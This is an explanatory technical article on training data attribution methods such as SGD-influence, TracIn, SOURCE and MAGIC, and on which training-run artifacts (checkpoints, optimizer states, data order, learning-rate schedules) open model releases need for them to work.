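# Training-run artifacts that open model releases need for data attribution

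## What trajectory attribution computes from a training run

Training data attribution estimates how individual training examples shaped a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model and a query, usually a text on which someone wants to explain the model's behaviour, and scores every example in the training corpus by how much it raised or lowered the model's error on the query. People use these scores to find mislabelled data, choose data for the next model and trace a fault to its source. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) adds copyright disputes and fair payment for data to these uses.

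Trajectory attribution follows an example through the steps of the training run that produced the model. Older methods start from the finished model and ignore how it was trained, which is reasonable if training always ends in the same place. That condition doesn't hold for large language models. They often pass over each text only once, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a text's position in the training sequence changes its effect on the model. Outsiders need a record of the run to follow it, and a developer who publishes only the final weights doesn't provide one.

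### One training step

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. θ stands for the vector of all the weights, which has billions of entries in a large language model. Training starts from random values and changes them step by step.

At step t the training program takes a small group of examples from the corpus, the batch Bₜ. For a language model, an example is a sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software has cut the text. The program runs the model on each example z and computes the loss ℓ(z, θₜ), a number that is large when the model predicted the text badly. Then it computes the gradient ∇ℓ(z, θₜ), a vector with one entry per weight, which tells how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A small move against the gradient lowers the loss, and the learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the move. In plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with b examples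 in the batch, the update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ηₜ/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ), summed over the examples z in Bₜ.

The run stops after n such steps, with final weights θₙ. Developers of current language models mostly use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each entry of the gradient using running averages of its earlier values, but plain SGD is enough to show how attribution works.

### What a training record holds

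The training record is everything a developer releases about a run beyond the final weights. Weight checkpoints take up the most space in it; each is the vector θₜ saved at one step. The optimizer state is whatever the update rule carries over from one step to the next. Plain SGD has none, while Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, a first and a second moment. The PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) explains that the weights alone are enough to run a model, but resuming training also requires the optimizer state. A checkpoint with both is often two to three times larger than the model. A full training state also includes the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data, so that training can continue from that step.

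The learning-rate schedule sets ηₜ at each step. The data order records which token sequences were in which batch at each step. The corpus alone does not contain this information, since the same texts can be trained on in any order. A seed is the number that initializes a random generator. For a given codebase, it determines the initial weights, the shuffling of the data or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). The code defines the model, the loss and the update, and the logs record what the developer measured during training, such as the loss at each step.

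Release standards require some of the artifacts that trajectory attribution uses. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how complete a model release is, requires checkpoints and optimizer states from "key intermediate stages" for its top class, along with log files, training data and training code. Data order is not one of its 17 components, so a release could earn the top grade without listing which texts the model saw at each step.

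### Removing one example from one step

Suppose the run used the example z* at step s. The leave-one-out effect in one run is the change in the loss on the query q if the developer had dropped z* from that batch and had run all later steps on the same batches:

effect = ℓ(q, θ′ₙ) − ℓ(q, θₙ),

where θ′ₙ are the final weights of the run without z*. A positive effect means that z* helped, because the loss would have been higher without it. The idea goes back to Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, who gave the difference in weights, θ′ − θ, the name SGD-influence. The imagined run starts from the same initial weights and uses the same learning rates. It even keeps the divisor b, so the remaining examples in the batch contribute exactly what they did before.

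The classical leave-one-out question is what would happen if someone retrained the model without z*. For a neural network, this question has no single answer, because retraining with a different initialization or data order produces different weights even on identical data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) shows that this randomness sets a minimum error for any prediction about a retrained model, and that the minimum falls to zero when the data order, the initialization and every other random choice are fixed. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, instead prefer an average over many runs, because the effect on any single run may be noisy and idiosyncratic. The average suits a researcher comparing training recipes, but explaining why one released model behaves as it does requires the effect in the run that produced it.

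To compute that effect exactly, one would have to train again from step s onward for every example of interest. Hara and colleagues derived an estimate that avoids this. Let dₜ = θ′ₜ − θₜ be the gap between the two runs just before step t. At step s both runs stand at θₛ, and the only difference is one missing term in the sum. The update subtracts gradients, so leaving one out adds it back:

dₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ/b) ∇ℓ(z*, θₛ).

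This much is exact. From then on both runs use the same batches but evaluate the gradients at slightly different weights. To first order, the two average gradients at step t differ by Hₜdₜ, where the Hessian Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's average loss at θₜ. It describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Each later step therefore turns the gap into

dₜ₊₁ ≈ dₜ − ηₜHₜdₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) dₜ,

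with I the identity matrix. Chaining all the later steps, and multiplying by the gradient of the query loss at the end, gives the SGD-influence formula:

effect ≈ ∇ℓ(q, θₙ)ᵀ · (I − ηₙ₋₁Hₙ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) · (ηₛ/b) ∇ℓ(z*, θₛ).

Differentiating the final model through the sequence of updates is called unrolling. If the run used z* several times, the sum has one such term for each use.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
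|---|---|---|
| s | the step that used z* | data order |
| z*, Bₜ | the example; the batch at step t | corpus and data order |
| b | number of examples in a batch | training code or data order |
| ηₛ, ηₜ | learning rates at step s and at each later step | learning-rate schedule |
| θₛ, θₜ | weights at step s and at each later step | weight checkpoints |
| ∇ℓ(z*, θₛ) | the example's gradient at its own step | computed from the checkpoint at s, the text of z* and the model code |
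| Hₜ | curvature of the loss on a later batch | computed from the checkpoint at t, the batch at t and the model code |
| ∇ℓ(q, θₙ) | gradient of the query loss at the end | computed from the final weights and the user's own query |
| I | identity matrix | a constant |

A release of final weights supplies only θₙ from the table. The table omits optimizer states because plain SGD has none, but the computation includes them if the run used Adam. A seed is used indirectly, to reconstruct the data order.

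The long product in the middle describes how later training changes the effect of an example. Wang and colleagues give the case of an early text about quantum computing, which keeps its influence if it remains one of a few such texts but ends up with little if many similar texts follow, because the model learns much the same thing from them. When they trained a 410-million-parameter language model and scored its batches, influence on the final model was high for a very short stretch at the start, low for a long time, and then rose again towards the end.

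In practice, the program works backwards from the last training step to the first, starting with u, the gradient of the query loss at the final weights. At each step it scores every example in the batch by the dot product of u with that example's gradient, times ηₜ/b, and then replaces u by u − ηₜHₜu. One backward pass scores the whole corpus for one query, and the program computes only the product Hₜu, never the full matrix Hₜ. For this pass, the training loop of Hara and colleagues saves the batch indices, learning rate and weights at every step. No large release includes weights from every step. Later methods don't need them all to be saved, including SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues, which uses a handful of checkpoints, and MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through the whole run by replaying it.

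### A run of two steps

A model with a single weight θ shows what each artifact contributes. Let the loss on a training example x be ½(θ − x)². The gradient is then θ − x, and the Hessian is always 1. The weight starts at 0, and each batch holds one example.

The run trains on x = 1 first, at learning rate 0.5. The gradient is −1, so the weight moves from 0 to 0.5. The run then trains on x = 3 at learning rate 0.1. The gradient is −2.5, so the weight ends at 0.75. Without x = 1, the weight would still be 0 before the step on x = 3 and would end at 0.3. Dropping x = 1 therefore changes the final weight by −0.45. The formula gives the same number by multiplying the gradient −1 by its learning rate 0.5 and by the factor 1 − 0.1 · 1 = 0.9 for the later step.

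If the examples are swapped and the rates stay in place, the run trains on x = 3 at rate 0.5, which takes the weight to 1.5, and then on x = 1 at rate 0.1, which lowers it to 1.45. Dropping x = 1 now changes the end point by +0.05. The corpus and the schedule are the same, but the effect is nine times smaller and has the opposite sign. Someone who had both examples and both learning rates, but not the data order, could not tell which effect applied.

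A wrong learning-rate schedule distorts the result less severely. Suppose an outsider knows the original order and the weights at each step but not the learning rates, and assumes a constant 0.3, the average of the two true values. The formula then gives 0.3 · 0.7 · (−1) = −0.21, less than half the true change.

The estimate can be wrong even when every input is correct. Suppose the query loss is ½(θ − 2)². Its gradient at the final weight is 0.75 − 2 = −1.25, so the estimated effect on the loss is −1.25 · −0.45 = 0.5625. The true effect is the loss at 0.3 minus the loss at 0.75, which is 1.445 − 0.78125 = 0.66375. The formula uses a linear approximation of the query loss near the final weight, and the omitted curvature accounts for the whole difference of 0.10125. The estimated change in the weight is exact in this toy model because the Hessian is constant. In a neural network, the Hessian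 changes as the weights move, and each later step adds its own error.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of trajectory attribution into three types. Config-level error arises when the formula doesn't match the actual training procedure, for example because the learning rate was guessed. Algorithm-level error comes from approximations, such as linear approximation. System-level error, which they found to be small, comes from rounding and nondeterministic GPU calculations. A fuller release can fix only the config-level error. They write that batches and learning rates are easy to match by replaying the training log, but this is possible only if the log was recorded and released.

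Even with a complete record, the error in attribution estimates depends heavily on the run. Deng and colleagues retrained models with single examples dropped and compared the true effects with estimates from a formula matched to the run's optimizer. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation between the two was 0.79 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and only 0.09 at 10⁻³. For the language model GPT-2, it fell from 0.84 at 10⁻⁵ to 0.73 at 10⁻⁴. The error also grew with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Theory does not settle how large the error becomes in long runs. The bound that Hara and colleagues proved for neural networks grows rapidly with the number of steps, while Wang and colleagues derive one that stays fixed if the learning rate is suitably small and further assumptions hold.

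### Influence functions and TracIn

Two older estimates make do with fewer artifacts. The influence function, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning, needs only the final weights and the corpus, together with the code to run the model. For a corpus of N examples, the estimated change in the query loss on removing z* is

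(1/N) · ∇ℓ(q, θₙ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z*, θₙ),

where H is the Hessian of the average loss over the whole corpus at the final weights. No step number, learning rate or earlier checkpoint appears in it. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, in which case the path to the minimum is irrelevant. Koh and Liang found a close match with actual retraining for a simple classifier that meets these conditions, and argued that the scores stay informative for models that do not.

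The two-step run does not meet these conditions. At convergence, the weight would be 2 with both examples and 3 without x = 1, a change of +1. The run stopped at 0.75, where the influence function estimates a change of ½ · (0.75 − 1) = −0.125. This matches neither the +1 at convergence nor the −0.45 in the actual run. A related defect matters more for language models, whose corpora contain many repeated texts. Wang and colleagues note that two identical copies of a text always receive the same score, even if one came at the start of training and the other at the end.

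TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, does use the run. It credits an example with the drop in query loss at each step that used it. To first order this is

TracIn(z*, q) = Σ (ηₜ/b) · ∇ℓ(q, θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z*, θₜ), summed over the steps t that used z*.

A positive product of the two gradients means that the update on z* also lowered the loss on the query. In this form TracIn needs the data order, the learning rates and the weights at every step that used the example. The practical version, TracInCP, sums over k saved checkpoints instead:

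TracInCP(z*, q) = Σ ηᵢ · ∇ℓ(q, θᵢ) · ∇ℓ(z*, θᵢ), summed over the checkpoints i = 1, …, k.

Trajectory attribution needs the checkpoints, the learning rate around each one and the text of z*, but not the data order. The derivation assumes that, between neighbouring checkpoints, the run visited every example exactly once and kept the learning rate constant. Pruthi and colleagues see some merit in ignoring the order, since another run would have shuffled the data differently. That argument is fair for questions about the training recipe but poor for questions about a particular released model.

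TracIn also differs from the leave-one-out effect. In the two-step run, the update on x = 1 lowered the query loss from 2 to 1.125, a drop of 0.875, for which the first-order formula gives 0.5 · (−2) · (−1) = 1. Yet removing the example would have raised the final loss by only 0.66375. Without x = 1, the later step on x = 3 would have started from a higher query loss and lowered it by more, 0.555 instead of about 0.344, offsetting part of the lost reduction. TracIn does not account for this because it has no counterpart to the product of (I − ηH) factors. The checkpoint version adds another approximation by using gradients from saved checkpoints. From a single checkpoint saved right after the step on x = 1, where the weight is 0.5, it gives 0.5 · (−1.5) · (−0.5) = 0.375.

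The quality of these approximations varies on real networks. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order formula and the actual change in loss at each step. Using a few checkpoints instead of every step is riskier, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that it may undermine accuracy. But it works on runs that have already finished. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses intermediate checkpoints of an existing run to estimate influence without retraining, and reports that texts on science, technology, engineering and mathematics gain importance late in training.

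### The linear datamodeling score

The usual yardstick for comparing attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, defined. The evaluator draws m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the corpus, all of the same size, trains a model on each and records its loss on the query. A second list comes from the attribution method alone: for each subset, the evaluator adds up the scores of the examples in it, with the sign reversed where, as in the formulas above, a positive score means a lower loss. Then

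LDS = ρ(losses of the m retrained models, summed scores of the m subsets),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. The value is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the same order as retraining does and about 0 if its scores are unrelated to the outcome. The published figure is normally an average over many queries.

Papers differ in what they hold fixed when they retrain models to compute the LDS. Bae and colleagues train up to 100 times on each of 100 subsets with different random choices and average the results, so their LDS tests predictions about the typical model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, fix every source of randomness so that the models differ only in the examples removed, and their LDS tests predictions about one run. The first kind of LDS is weak evidence of how well a method explains a particular released model.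 To compute the second kind for a released model, an outsider would have to reproduce the developer's initial weights and data order and pay for the retraining. Park and colleagues estimate that an LDS needs 100 to 500 models, so evaluations have used small ones. The largest model in Bae and colleagues' experiments had 120 million parameters. The LDS compares only rankings, so halving every effect a method estimates would not change its score.

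## Intermediate weight checkpoints

Exact unrolling needs the state of the run at every step, because each factor I − ηₜHₜ in the SGD-influence formula has its own Hessian. For a model with 152 million weights and a run of 91,553 steps, saving the weights at every step would take about 56 terabytes at four bytes per weight, and saving Adam's two moments as well would bring the total to about 167 terabytes. As of 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 weights.

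Earlier shortcuts omitted part of the calculation. Hara and colleagues considered unrolling only the last epoch (the last pass over the data) for larger models, which leaves out the effect of examples used before it. This saves no computation for a language model trained on each text once, because its only epoch is also its last. Another method, HYDRA, sets the Hessian to zero, which removes the long product from the formula, but Bae and colleagues found that good scores depend on an accurate Hessian.

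Newer methods either approximate the run from a few checkpoints or save a few full training states and recompute the others.

| Method | Saved states it needs | What each must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1, from the end of training | weights |
| TracInCP | a few | weights |
| SOURCE | a few, six in most of its experiments | weights |
| Exact unrolling | one for every step | weights for plain SGD, weights and moments for Adam |
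| REPLAY, used by MAGIC | a few at a time, the rest recomputed | full training state |

### SOURCE

SOURCE (segmented stationary unrolling for counterfactual estimation), by Bae and colleagues, divides the training run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each.

1. Cut the run into L segments. The cuts can follow real stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning, or simply divide the run into equal parts. The main experiments used six checkpoints in three equal segments, for early, middle and late training.

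2. Average within each segment. The program computes the gradient of the example z* and the Hessian at each checkpoint in the segment and averages them, giving g and H. It averages the learning rate over all K steps of the segment, giving η. These averages replace the separate values at each step.

3. Work out how much of an earlier change survives the segment. The exact formula multiplies K different factors I − ηₜHₜ. With constant values the product becomes a power, which is close to a matrix exponential:

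   S = (I − ηH)ᴷ ≈ exp(−ηKH).

4. Add up what z* itself contributes during the segment. If the run draws its batches at random from a corpus of N examples, z* has the same chance of appearing at every step. Each appearance changes the weights, and the remaining steps of the segment shrink that change. The sum is a geometric series:

   r = (1/N) · (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g.

5. Carry each contribution through the later segments. With three segments,

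   effect ≈ ∇ℓ(q, θₙ)ᵀ · (r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁).

The two matrix expressions are easiest to understand along one eigenvector of the Hessian at a time. The eigenvectors are perpendicular, and the curvature along each is a single number σ. Training settles quickly in directions where σ is large, because the loss curves steeply, and moves slowly where σ is small, because the loss is nearly flat. The table uses a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a segment of K = 100 steps, so ηK = 10.

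| Curvature σ | Share of an earlier change that survives, exp(−ηKσ) | Multiplier on the gradient in SOURCE, (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ | Multiplier in the influence function, 1/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 1,000 |

In the steep direction, the segment erases almost all of the earlier data's effect on the weights. The segment's own data has the effect the influence function predicts, because training has had time to converge. In the flat direction, earlier changes remain almost intact, and the segment's own gradients add up, which gives a multiplier close to ηK. The influence function assumes convergence here too, so it overstates the effect of the segment's data a hundredfold.

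Users of influence functions usually limit this error by adding a constant, called the damping, to every curvature and tuning it by hand. Bae and colleagues show that SOURCE with a single segment behaves much like an influence function with damping of 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 in the table.

SOURCE can be computed without knowing when the run used z*, because it averages over the possible steps. This makes it less accurate for a particular order, as in the two-step run on x = 1 and x = 3. Treated as a single segment, that run has K = 2, η = 0.3 and H = 1. With checkpoints at weights 0 and 0.5, the average gradient of x = 1 is −0.75. SOURCE then estimates that dropping x = 1 changes the final weight by ½ · (1 − e⁻⁰·⁶) · (−0.75) ≈ −0.17. The true change was −0.45 in that order and +0.05 in the reverse order, an average of −0.20. Two steps are far too few for the approximations to be good, but the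 estimate is close to the average over orders and far from the effect in the actual run. Someone who knows which segment used an example can restrict the calculation to that segment, as Bae and colleagues did for models trained on one dataset and then on another.

For a real network the Hessian is too large to write down, so SOURCE uses EK-FAC, an approximation that builds each layer's matrix out of much smaller ones and makes its eigenvectors easy to find. EK-FAC also rules out negative curvature, which keeps exp(−ηKσ) between 0 and 1. If σ were negative, the exponential would grow without limit. The whole calculation takes as much compute as one influence-function calculation for each checkpoint. A variant that first averages the weights in each segment needs only one per segment.

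In tests on small models for tabular data, images and text, SOURCE nearly always had a higher LDS than TracIn, influence functions and TRAK, an attribution method by Park and colleagues. Bae and colleagues also tested a setting where influence functions are weakest, stopping training after three epochs on partly corrupted data. Influence functions fell behind TracIn, while SOURCE, using one checkpoint per epoch, stayed ahead of both. Every method was much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example than the effect of removing large groups.

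### REPLAY and MAGIC

MAGIC computes, without averaging, the exact derivative of the query loss with respect to the weight of every training example in one particular run. The REPLAY algorithm makes this practical. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* to compute metagradients, which are derivatives taken through a whole training run.

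The backward pass resembles the one for SGD-influence but has a larger state. For Adam, the state at step t is sₜ = (θₜ, mₜ, vₜ), which contains the weights and the first and second moments. At each step, the program loads sₜ and the batch Bₜ, differentiates that one update to score the batch, and passes the derivative with respect to all of sₜ back to step t − 1.

The states have to be available in reverse order, but not all at once. If training is deterministic, a program can recover any state by starting from an earlier one and running the same steps again. Saving every other state halves the storage and adds half a training run of computation. REPLAY applies this idea repeatedly. It divides the run into k parts and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last part, divides it into k smaller parts, and repeats this until it holds k consecutive states. After differentiating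 through those states, it deletes them and moves to the preceding stretch.

For n training steps, this takes about k · logₖ(n) stored states and 1 + logₖ(n) times the computation of training, not counting the differentiation. The following figures are for a run of 10,000 steps.

| Scheme | States stored at once | Training steps computed |
|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Save every other state | 5,000 | 15,000 |
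| REPLAY, k = 100 | about 200 | 30,000 |
| REPLAY, k = 10 | about 40 | 50,000 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | about 27 | about 143,000 |

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source attribution library from the research group EleutherAI. Its MAGIC program offers the original scheme and a variant in which computation grows only in proportion to the number of training steps, while disk space and memory grow with the square root of that number. For 10,000 steps, the variant keeps on the order of 100 states on disk and 100 in memory. With a saved state every 100 steps, the program has to rerun each stretch only once.

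Weight files alone can't replace these saved states. A rerun that starts from the right weights but with Adam's moments empty takes a different first step and diverges from the original run. The moments also carry influence, since an example's gradient stays in the running averages and affects later updates. The rerun also has to repeat the data order and every other random choice. Engstrom and colleagues point out that even plain SGD is not reversible in general and that methods built to be reversible suffer from rounding errors, so running the updates backwards from the final weights is not a reliable alternative to saving states.

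MAGIC takes a lot of compute when there are many queries, because each needs its own backward pass. Ilyas and Engstrom put the compute per query at three to five times that of training the model. Since differentiation is linear, one pass can also score a weighted mixture of queries, and Chen and colleagues use this to estimate the scores for many queries from fewer passes. Using fewer passes makes the scores much less accurate. For 500 queries on a 92-million-parameter language model, 500 passes gave an LDS of 0.995, 100 passes gave 0.55 and 50 gave 0.39. Even the full calculation covered only a fine-tuning stage that began from a fixed checkpoint.

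The computed derivative also has to be useful. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training recipes often produce infinite metagradients, and they got usable ones by changing the recipe, for instance by scaling down the output of the network's last layer. Someone studying a finished run can't change its recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom's simpler remedy is to begin the attribution a few hundred steps into training, which leaves the data before that point without scores.

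### The Bergson comparison

Quirke and colleagues tested four methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, on WikiText, a dataset of Wikipedia text. They then retrained it 400 times with some of the data left out and compared the outcomes with each method's predictions for 50 queries.

| Method | What it uses from the run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every state, saved or recomputed | 0.983 |
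| SOURCE | a few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | one checkpoint | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | one checkpoint | 0.184 |

EK-FAC here means the influence function computed with the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian. TrackStar, a variant for very large corpora, compresses the gradients, which probably explains part of its lower score.

Predictions improved with more information about the run, but unevenly. Using several checkpoints instead of one raised the LDS by 0.13, and using every state raised it by another 0.60. The comparison probably favours MAGIC because it keeps the data order fixed during retraining, as Ilyas and Engstrom do. MAGIC predicts the result for that specific order, whereas SOURCE estimates an average over orders.

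The experiment covers only fine-tuning, where exact differentiation is easier than in pretraining because runs are short and start from a model that already works. The largest MAGIC calculation that Quirke and colleagues report, on a model with 7 billion parameters, also covers only fine-tuning. They fine-tuned small add-on matrices on 130 million tokens and scored each token for its effect on biosecurity knowledge. Removing the top-scoring tenth of the tokens and retraining raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random tenth.

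Quirke and colleagues note that for models published only as final weights, such as Llama and Qwen, MAGIC and SOURCE can attribute only the user's own fine-tuning.

### MAGIC on pretraining runs

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on two language models trained from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that required multiplying first and then adding. The 200 test problems required adding first and then multiplying, an order that never occurred in training. One model had 86 million parameters and trained for 30,518 steps on 1 billion tokens. The other had 152 million parameters and trained for 91,553 steps on 3 billion tokens.

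Attribution through the full run of the 86-million-parameter model failed. As the program worked backwards, the metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of between 10⁵³ and 10⁶⁶, which exceeds the largest number in the usual 32-bit format, about 3 × 10³⁸. The calculation overflowed, and 44.7 per cent of the scores were infinite or undefined.

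Lee and colleagues then repeated the run exactly and capped the metagradient during the backward pass. Every score was finite but predicted little, with an LDS of 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each LDS came from only 12 retrained models, too few to distinguish a weak correlation from none, but a method as accurate as MAGIC is in fine-tuning should have done far better even with so few. Changing the optimizer to keep the derivatives small did not help either. AdamW divides each update by the square root of the second moment, and a constant added under that root prevents division by very small numbers. At the larger values they tried for this constant, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 189 for the ordinary recipe.

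Short stretches of training gave very different results. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the 152-million-parameter model from the period in which it learned the arithmetic. They trained from each checkpoint for another 100 steps and attributed only those steps, using blocks of 512 tokens as the training examples. They then repeated each 100-step run 48 times from the same saved state, with the blocks in the same order, leaving out a different 1 per cent of the blocks each time.

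| Step at which the window starts | Test problems solved at that point | Median LDS | Range over eight queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 2,114 | 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 2,718 | 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 4,530 | 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The lowest value came from the window in which the skill was just appearing. A simple score, the product of each block's gradient and the query's gradient at the window's starting checkpoint, reached only 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows tested on the 152-million-parameter model. On the smaller model it stayed between −0.08 and 0.10. Its rankings still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the helpful blocks and web text among the harmful ones, so a plausible ranking is not evidence of a correct one. The study has no result for SOURCE, which hit a 24-hour limit while still working on its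 first segment.

The accuracy fell over longer windows. With 256 blocks per step on the smaller model, windows of 100 steps had an LDS between 0.57 and 0.94, but the LDS was 0.28 at 200 steps and −0.08 at 400. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that first-order errors add up over the remaining steps. Batch size may also matter. A window with 64 blocks per step scored 0.08, but it also ran for more steps than the windows with large batches, so the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of window length.

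Even accurate rankings applied only to the run that produced them. Lee and colleagues trained on identical blocks in windows that differed in batch size, optimizer or damping constant, and the rankings from any two windows had correlations of −0.01 to 0.09. Across seeds, the correlations were 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5 per cent of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. An outsider without a released model's saved states therefore cannot train a similar model and use its block scores instead.

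Scores for whole kinds of data were more stable. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal descriptions and code. In most runs, worked examples and isolated facts were about twice as common in both the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks and the most harmful 5 per cent as in the whole corpus. The model was therefore sensitive to these formats, but this does not show that they helped overall.

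To measure the overall benefit, Lee and colleagues deleted one format at a time and trained for eight epochs from the checkpoint at which the skill appeared. The model solved none of the test problems without worked examples, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. It solved 126 without isolated facts and about 140 without verbal descriptions or code. Worked examples share the format of the test, so part of their effect may come from teaching the model how to lay out an answer. A similar run may be enough to find out which kinds of data matter, but answering a question about particular texts requires the original run.

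### Full states or more weight files

Adam's moments roughly triple the size of a checkpoint, so a developer with room for 150 weight files could instead publish about 50 full states, which may well be more useful. SOURCE and TracInCP would still work, since each full state contains the weights. Extra weight files allow shorter segments and better averages, but SOURCE worked with six checkpoints in its small-scale tests, and each additional one makes it slower. Full states also make it possible to rerun a short window of training and differentiate through it, which widely spaced weight files cannot support, however many there are. The compute needed for a window does not depend on the length of pretraining.

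The 152-million-parameter run hit a time limit at step 88,788, and Lee and colleagues resumed it from a saved state containing the weights, optimizer state, position in the data and random-number state. Loading this state was quick, but rebuilding the tokenized dataset took most of the 2.35 hours of preparation for 0.7 hours of training. Releasing the tokenized data would spare users that work.

Window attribution measures how a text changed the model by the end of the window, perhaps 100 steps later. Unlike the leave-one-out effect on the final model, it does not include how the rest of training altered that change. No method in these experiments has accurately traced the effects of individual texts from early pretraining to the final weights. Running SOURCE on a series of checkpoints is the more practical way to estimate those effects, but its accuracy is untested at this scale.

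These experiments also have not shown that windows work on the original steps of a finished run. The four windows at 152 million parameters were new continuations on data the model had not yet seen. They used 512 blocks per step and a constant learning rate, whereas the original run used 64 blocks and a declining rate. They also used a constant of 10⁻⁶ under the square root in AdamW, which standard AdamW does not have. Without it, a test window on the smaller model gave infinite or undefined scores. An outsider could add the constant and study a slightly altered continuation of a released model, but would have to retrain a few dozen times to check that the scores hold.

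The timing of the saved states matters as much as their number. All four windows began in the first 5 per cent of the run, and the model went from solving none of the test problems to solving 174 between the first window and the last. Fifty states spread evenly over the 91,553 steps would be about 1,800 steps apart, so only one or two would fall in that period. A developer with limited storage would do better to save full states often early in the run and less often later, and to publish each one with the batches and learning rates of the next few hundred steps.

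## Optimizer states and learning-rate schedules

The SGD-influence formula assumes that each weight changes in proportion to its gradient. Under AdamW, the size of the change also depends on the optimizer's two moment estimates, so an example's effect depends on values that are not in the weights or the corpus.

### The AdamW update

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) derived AdamW from the optimizer Adam. Let gₜ be the average gradient over the batch Bₜ. At each step, the program does the following for each weight separately.

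1. Update the first moment, a running average of the gradients: mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ.

2. Update the second moment, a running average of their squares: vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ².

3. Correct both averages for having started at zero: m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵏ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵏ), where k is the number of updates since then, including this one.

4. Move the weight: θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ)θₜ − ηₜ · m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε).

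The usual defaults are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight decay λ pulls every weight towards zero. Step 4 follows the convention of Deng and colleagues, who multiply λ by the full learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter multiply it only by the schedule's relative factor, which is typically 1 at the peak. With λ = 0.1 and a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the first convention shrinks each weight by 0.003 per cent per step at the peak and the second by 10 per cent. A published value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without the code. Older versions of Adam add the decay term to the gradient, so it passes through both moments and weights with large past gradients decay less.

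Two weights with the same gradient can move by very different amounts. In the table, each batch holds one example, both first moments start at zero, the learning rate is 0.001, and there is no weight decay. The run is far enough along that bias correction doesn't matter.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of earlier gradients | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Second moment before the step | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
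| Gradient of the new example | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First moment after the step | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Move | −0.0001 | −0.00001 |

Suppose a training example has a gradient of 0.01 for both weight A and weight B, and the query loss has a gradient of 1 for A and −3 for B. The dot product of the raw gradients is 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02, so TracIn would score the example as harmful. But the optimizer moves A by −0.0001 and B by −0.00001, which changes the query loss by −0.0001 + 0.00003 = −0.00007, an improvement. The dot product has the wrong sign because it doesn't account for the difference in the weights' second moments.

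The example also affects updates after its own step. With β₁ = 0.9, only a tenth of its gradient enters the first update. The first moment carries the rest into later updates, and about 65 per cent of the total has reached the weights after ten steps. The second moment can retain a gradient's influence for much longer. A squared gradient's contribution to it halves in 693 steps at β₂ = 0.999, but in only 14 steps at β₂ = 0.95. During that time, an example with an unusually large gradient makes later updates to the same weights smaller.

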